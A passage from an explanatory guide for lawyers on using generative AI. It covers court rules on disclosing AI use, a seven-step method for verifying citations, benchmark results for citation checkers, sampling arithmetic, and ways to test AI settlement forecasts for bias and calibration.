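Under the same Florida rule, the signer represents only "to the best of" her knowledge that there are good grounds for the filing. The new clause on authorities has no such qualification. On a literal reading, a lawyer who checks carefully but misses a fake case has broken the rule, although the judge may decide not to penalise her.

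### Verifying the work and disclosing the tool

A duty to verify makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its accuracy, while a duty to disclose requires her to tell the court that she used AI. She could meet one duty without the other, for example by disclosing that she used ChatGPT but filing a brief that cites invented cases.

US courts have different rules on disclosing AI use. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, collects several examples. In the Northern District of Texas, lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also requires lawyers to identify the passages the AI system generated, explain which tool they used and how, and certify that every citation is accurate. In New York,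 according to the National Law Review, individual judges set their own requirements. Florida's Supreme Court, however, barred the state's lower courts from requiring AI disclosures or certificates, because local orders had imposed different duties in different courts.

Disclosing AI use gives the judge and the opponent a reason to check a filing more closely, and filling in the statement may remind a careless lawyer to check the filing too. *Mandatory AI Disclosures*, an article on the Vermont Law Review's website, argues for a single federal rule so that lawyers would no longer face different requirements in different courtrooms. The Civil Justice Council saw a possible benefit when people have no lawyer, since a declaration could warn the court that the material may be wrong, but it also recognised that some people would ignore the requirement.

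On the other side, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is disclosure and certification of the use of generative AI really necessary?*, call the impulse behind such orders understandable but warn of "real disadvantages". According to eDiscovery Today's summary (2023), one is that the orders may curtail the use of AI, whether or not the judge intends that. The Civil Justice Council adds that lawyers may soon find it hard to say when they have used AI, because more and more legal software contains it. A court would have to decide which uses count, and each statement could lead to further questions and delay. Naming the tool might also suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software.

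Under an April order by Bill Davis (2026), a magistrate judge in Texas, the court will assume that a filing without an AI certificate was prepared without AI. A lawyer who searched a database without realising that a language model had ranked the results could therefore mislead the court by omitting the certificate.

In its final report, published in October 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended different rules for arguments and evidence. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, it rejected a general requirement for lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case or written arguments, or to name the tool. Their existing duty to be accurate would still apply. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that a witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not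 "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. An expert would have to give enough detail about AI's role for the other side to test the evidence. The rule committee has yet to draft the practice direction that would put these recommendations into effect.

It makes sense to distinguish between briefs and witness testimony. Knowing which program helped write a brief adds little, because anyone can check the brief's citations against published decisions. With testimony, there is no way to look up what the witness would have said without the program's help.

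### The seven checks on an argument

The checks below start with the quick ones, so that a lawyer doesn't spend an hour analysing a decision that doesn't exist. "The record" means the evidence and other papers properly before the court.

| Check | What the lawyer does | How software can help |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Opens the decision and matches the parties, court, date and docket number | Looks up every citation |
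| The quotation is exact | Compares it with the source and reads the sentences around it | Matches the text word for word |
| The holding supports the point | Separates what the court decided from what it only described | Flags weak support, with many misses |
| It is still good law | Runs a citator on the day of filing and reads any decision it flags | Finds later decisions that cite it |
| Each fact is in the record | Traces it to a page of evidence | Links statements to documents |
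| The brief deals with adverse authority | Looks for the other side's best decision and answers it | Searches for it and drafts the opposing argument |
| Nothing important is missing | Writes her own list before reading the tool's | Compares the two lists |

A search result does not prove that a decision exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of *Varghese*, a decision ChatGPT invented, to their databases after the judge in *Mata* attached it to his opinion as an example. They linked it to the other fake cases it cited, and removed it within a few days. Both services have also occasionally linked a fake case's citation to the real decision at that volume and page. They now put warnings on opinions that discuss fake citations, but a lawyer still has to open the document and confirm that it is the decision she meant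 to cite. A litigant without a subscription can look for it on the court's website or on CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions.

A slight misquotation can misstate the law. The government's brief in *Fivehouse* quoted a 2009 appeals court decision as holding that review "is limited to" the record the agency had before it. The original sentence says review is "typically limited" to that record, and the next sentence explains that courts have generally been willing to look beyond it in environmental cases. Software that matches text would have caught the altered words, but someone would still have had to read on to see that the passage introduced an exception.

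The lawyer should check facts against the client's other filings as well as the evidence. The mistaken section in *Disruptive Resources* contradicted the plaintiff's own position, an error that citation checks might not have caught. Reading the whole final draft would probably have revealed it.

Under the ABA's Model Rules, a lawyer must tell the court about authority from the controlling jurisdiction that directly contradicts her client's position if the opponent has not mentioned it. Suppose the engineer's lawyer asks a federal court in California to dismiss the company's claim because the complaint describes the company's secret too vaguely. She would have to cite the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision against that argument if the company's lawyers had not. A tool that retrieves only helpful cases won't show her that decision. She can start a new conversation, ask the tool to write the company's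 response, and check the authorities it cites there too.

A lawyer can use her own list of arguments to estimate roughly how many both she and the tool have missed. Suppose she lists six arguments, the tool lists eight, and four appear on both lists. The tool found four of her six, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the good arguments, there are 12 in total, since it listed eight. The two lists together contain ten, which leaves about two that neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

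The estimate is probably too low because it assumes that the two lists are independent. Obvious arguments will appear on both, which makes the tool look more thorough than it is. If the lawyer reads the tool's list before writing hers, she can learn nothing from the overlap.

### What automated citation checkers catch

Several products now do part of this work. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes one that runs inside Microsoft Word. It finds every citation in a brief and flags missing cases, formatting errors and sources whose meaning seems too far from the sentence they are supposed to support. Clearbrief does not use generative AI for this, so the checker can't invent authorities. It could still miss a sentence that states the opposite of a holding, because the two may be very similar in subject and wording.

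Filevine's citator is designed for cases where a later court has rejected only part of a decision. According to the company's release, quoted by Ambrogi, it checks the passage the lawyer selects, while other verification tools apply their signals to whole opinions. The ABA Journal advises buyers to ask which case-law database a checker relies on. If the database is incomplete, the checker may report a genuine decision as missing.

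These product descriptions don't measure how well the products work. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested fourteen language model configurations on the harder task of deciding whether a citation supports the statement attached to it. The models had to detect errors introduced into real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Some altered citations led to the wrong case, while others named the right case but gave a page that didn't support the statement.

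| Error introduced | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong case | 93–100% |
| Wrong page, citations from briefs | 52–83% |
| Wrong page, citations from court opinions | 37–61% |

When the models missed a wrong page, it was because the page dealt with the same subject. More reasoning and larger models helped, but GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 18% in briefs. Newer models may do better. A wrong page number is often a harmless slip, but a model that accepts a page because of its subject may also accept a real decision that doesn't support the point. Citing such decisions is a common error in AI-drafted briefs.

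A checker that flagged every citation would catch every error, so a buyer should also ask how often a product flags correct ones. A lawyer who keeps dismissing false alarms may eventually dismiss a warning about an actual error.

The need for checkers will probably grow even if language models improve. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations and used their errors to design a benchmark for automatic checkers. It found that hallucination rates had not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. It also argues that the burden of verification would keep growing even if the rates did fall, partly because somebody has to check the correct citations too.

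### Why a sample is not enough for a brief

If a brief cites 30 authorities and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If there is one error, a lawyer who checks 15 of the authorities at random has a 50% chance of missing it.

An automatic checker reduces the risk but does not remove it. If it caught 60% of the errors, the chance that a given authority was wrong and undetected would fall from 2% to 0.8%, and the chance of at least one undetected error in the brief would be about 21%.

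The 2% is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the tool and the subject. Errors may also come in groups, for example when a model gets a whole line of decisions wrong. Grouping makes an error-free brief more likely, but it also makes one bad citation a good reason to recheck all the others.

Random sampling has a different purpose, estimating how often a tool makes mistakes. Suppose a firm checks 60 random citations from the tool's past work and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, this would happen only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% of the time, so the firm can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Dividing three by the number of error-free checks gives the approximate upper limit at this confidence level, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors.

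A firm could reasonably use the result to choose between two products, or to decide how far to trust summaries of thousands of documents, a task for which Opinion 512 accepts testing on a subset. The firm would still need to check its briefs, because at an error rate of 5%, a brief with 30 authorities would have a 79% chance of containing at least one mistake.

### Testing a recommendation on strategy

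A lawyer who asks a tool only whether to settle gets an answer she can't examine. She should ask for the probability of each possible result and the assumptions behind each number, then check whether the numbers are consistent.

Suppose a tool gives the sensor company a 70% chance of beating the engineer at trial. The lawyer then asks about three things the company has to prove: that it took reasonable steps to protect the files, that they were valuable because they were secret, and that the engineer misappropriated them. The tool gives each an 80% chance, assuming the company has already proved the ones before it. The company needs all three, so its chance of winning is at most 0.8³, or about 51%, and lower if the engineer has another defence. This contradicts the 70% estimate. The lawyer doesn't know which number is wrong, but she knows not to base a settlement decision on the 70%.

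She can then change one assumption at a time to find which change reverses the advice, as a shift of about five percentage points did for the company's $150,000 offer. For example, she might ask how the forecast changes if the judge excludes the computer logs that show the copying, or if damages are half as large. If a small change in a doubtful number would reverse the advice, she should focus on that number.

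The lawyer next reverses the parties' roles and the order of their arguments, because language models can favour the person asking and simulated judges can favour whichever side comes first or last. The lawyer gives the tool the same neutral file and the same arguments in four separate conversations. The figures below are invented and show the company's chance of winning.

| The tool advises | Company's arguments first | Engineer's arguments first |
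|---|---|---|
| The company | 62% | 56% |
| The engineer | 50% | 44% |

The average forecast is 59% when the tool advises the company and 47% when it advises the engineer, so changing the client moves the forecast by 12 points. Changing the order moves it by six. The lawyer should repeat each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. She should also mention both the chance of winning and the chance of losing, so the wording does not bias the answer.

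The average of the four figures is 53%, but averaging removes only the effects she has tested. If the tool has the law on reverse engineering wrong, all four figures will be wrong in the same direction. The range is more useful than the average. If the engineer would go to trial when the company's chance was 44% but settle when it was 62%, the tool's figures don't show which she should do.

### Comparing forecasts with closed matters

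A firm can check a tool's calibration by running it on matters that have already ended, giving it only the documents that existed on a chosen date. The firm should choose the matters and define a win before it sees any forecasts. Otherwise someone may unintentionally leave out the matters on which the tool did badly.

Suppose the tool gave a 70% chance of winning to each of 40 matters, and the clients won 22. The expected number of wins is 40 × 0.7 = 28. The standard error, a measure of how far the total typically varies by chance, is √(40 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 2.9 wins, so 22 is about two standard errors below the expected number. If 70% had been right for every matter, 22 or fewer wins would have happened about 3% of the time, so the tool was probably overconfident about this firm's cases.

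The firm has learned less about what the forecast should have been. Its clients won 55% of the 40 matters, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%. That range is too wide to justify subtracting exactly 15 points from the tool's next forecast. Until more matters close, the firm could reasonably treat "70%" as a little better than even.

The calculation also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If 15 of them were claims about the same product before the same judge, one ruling might have decided them all, and the evidence against the tool would be much weaker.

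The model's training data may include the outcomes of some of the matters, whether in the published decision, news coverage or a later case that cites the result, and a tool with web search can find them online. Changing the parties' names may not help if the facts are distinctive. The firm should turn off web search and use matters that ended after the model's training did, or ones that settled privately and left no public record. This problem usually makes a tool look better than it is, so a poor result such as 22 wins is still informative, but 28 wins might show only that the model had memorized outcomes.

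Closed files also contain clients' confidential information. Opinion 512 requires informed consent before a lawyer puts such information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a general clause in the client's contract with the firm is not enough. A firm that can't get consent could instead record forecasts in its open matters, using a service with suitable terms, and score them as the matters end. That takes longer, but the results can't have been in the model's training data when it made the forecasts.

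### Whether the time saved survives the checking

Suppose a language model saves a lawyer six hours of drafting on a brief that cites 30 authorities. If checking each authority takes ten minutes, the checks take five hours and the lawyer saves one hour overall. At 12 minutes each, the lawyer saves no time, and at 15 minutes the brief takes an hour and a half longer than it would have without the model.

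The result depends on what the six hours include. A lawyer who drafts by hand also has to read the cases she cites, so if the six hours don't include that reading, some of the five hours is work she would have done anyway. She will also need less time to check decisions she already knows well. If software handles the lookups and text matching and cuts each check to six minutes, she saves three of the six hours.

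The tool may lower the client's bill only slightly. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time she spends writing prompts and reviewing the output, but not for the hours the tool saved her. In the example, she would bill only one hour less.

A lawyer under pressure may be tempted to skip the checks to keep all six hours saved. The government lawyer in *Fivehouse* testified that he accidentally saved another document over his draft, turned to AI in a panic, and then failed to verify the quotations. Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* quotes Judge Robert Numbers's advice to ask whether the time saved is worth the damage to one's career if the document turns out to be inaccurate.

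### Who signs off and who decides

One named lawyer, the one who signs the filing, should approve the final version. She can ask a colleague to look up the authorities, but she remains responsible for the result. Under Rule 11, her firm normally shares responsibility for a violation. After the problems in *Fivehouse* came to light, the US Attorney told the office's lawyers to verify each quotation or proposition personally in an actual case or other valid source.

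A short record makes it possible to show later that the inquiry was reasonable. For a filing, it could list:

- each authority, the page that supports the point, and who read it and when;
- the date of the last citator check;
- the evidence behind each important fact;
- any warning from a citation checker that the lawyer overrode, with her reason.

For advice on strategy, the lawyer should record the tool and its version, the question, the date, the probabilities and the assumptions. She should also write down her own estimate before she sees the tool's. These notes will often be work product, but she should write them knowing that a judge may read them.

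If a tool recommends accepting a $150,000 settlement, the client still decides whether to accept it. The ABA's Model Rules require a lawyer to follow the client's decision on settlement and, in a criminal case, on how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. The lawyer generally chooses the legal arguments and motions, after consulting the client about them.

The client needs to know how the lawyer arrived at her advice. Opinion 512 requires consultation when an AI system's output will influence a significant decision, and its examples include using AI to evaluate how a lawsuit may end. A lawyer in Florida may therefore have to tell her client about a forecast even though no Florida court can make her disclose AI use in a filing. To explain the forecast usefully, the engineer's lawyer would give the range of 44% to 62% as well as the average, describe what would change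 the estimate, and include her own view. The engineer could then reasonably accept an offer that looks poor on average, because she would rather keep her savings than risk them on roughly even odds.
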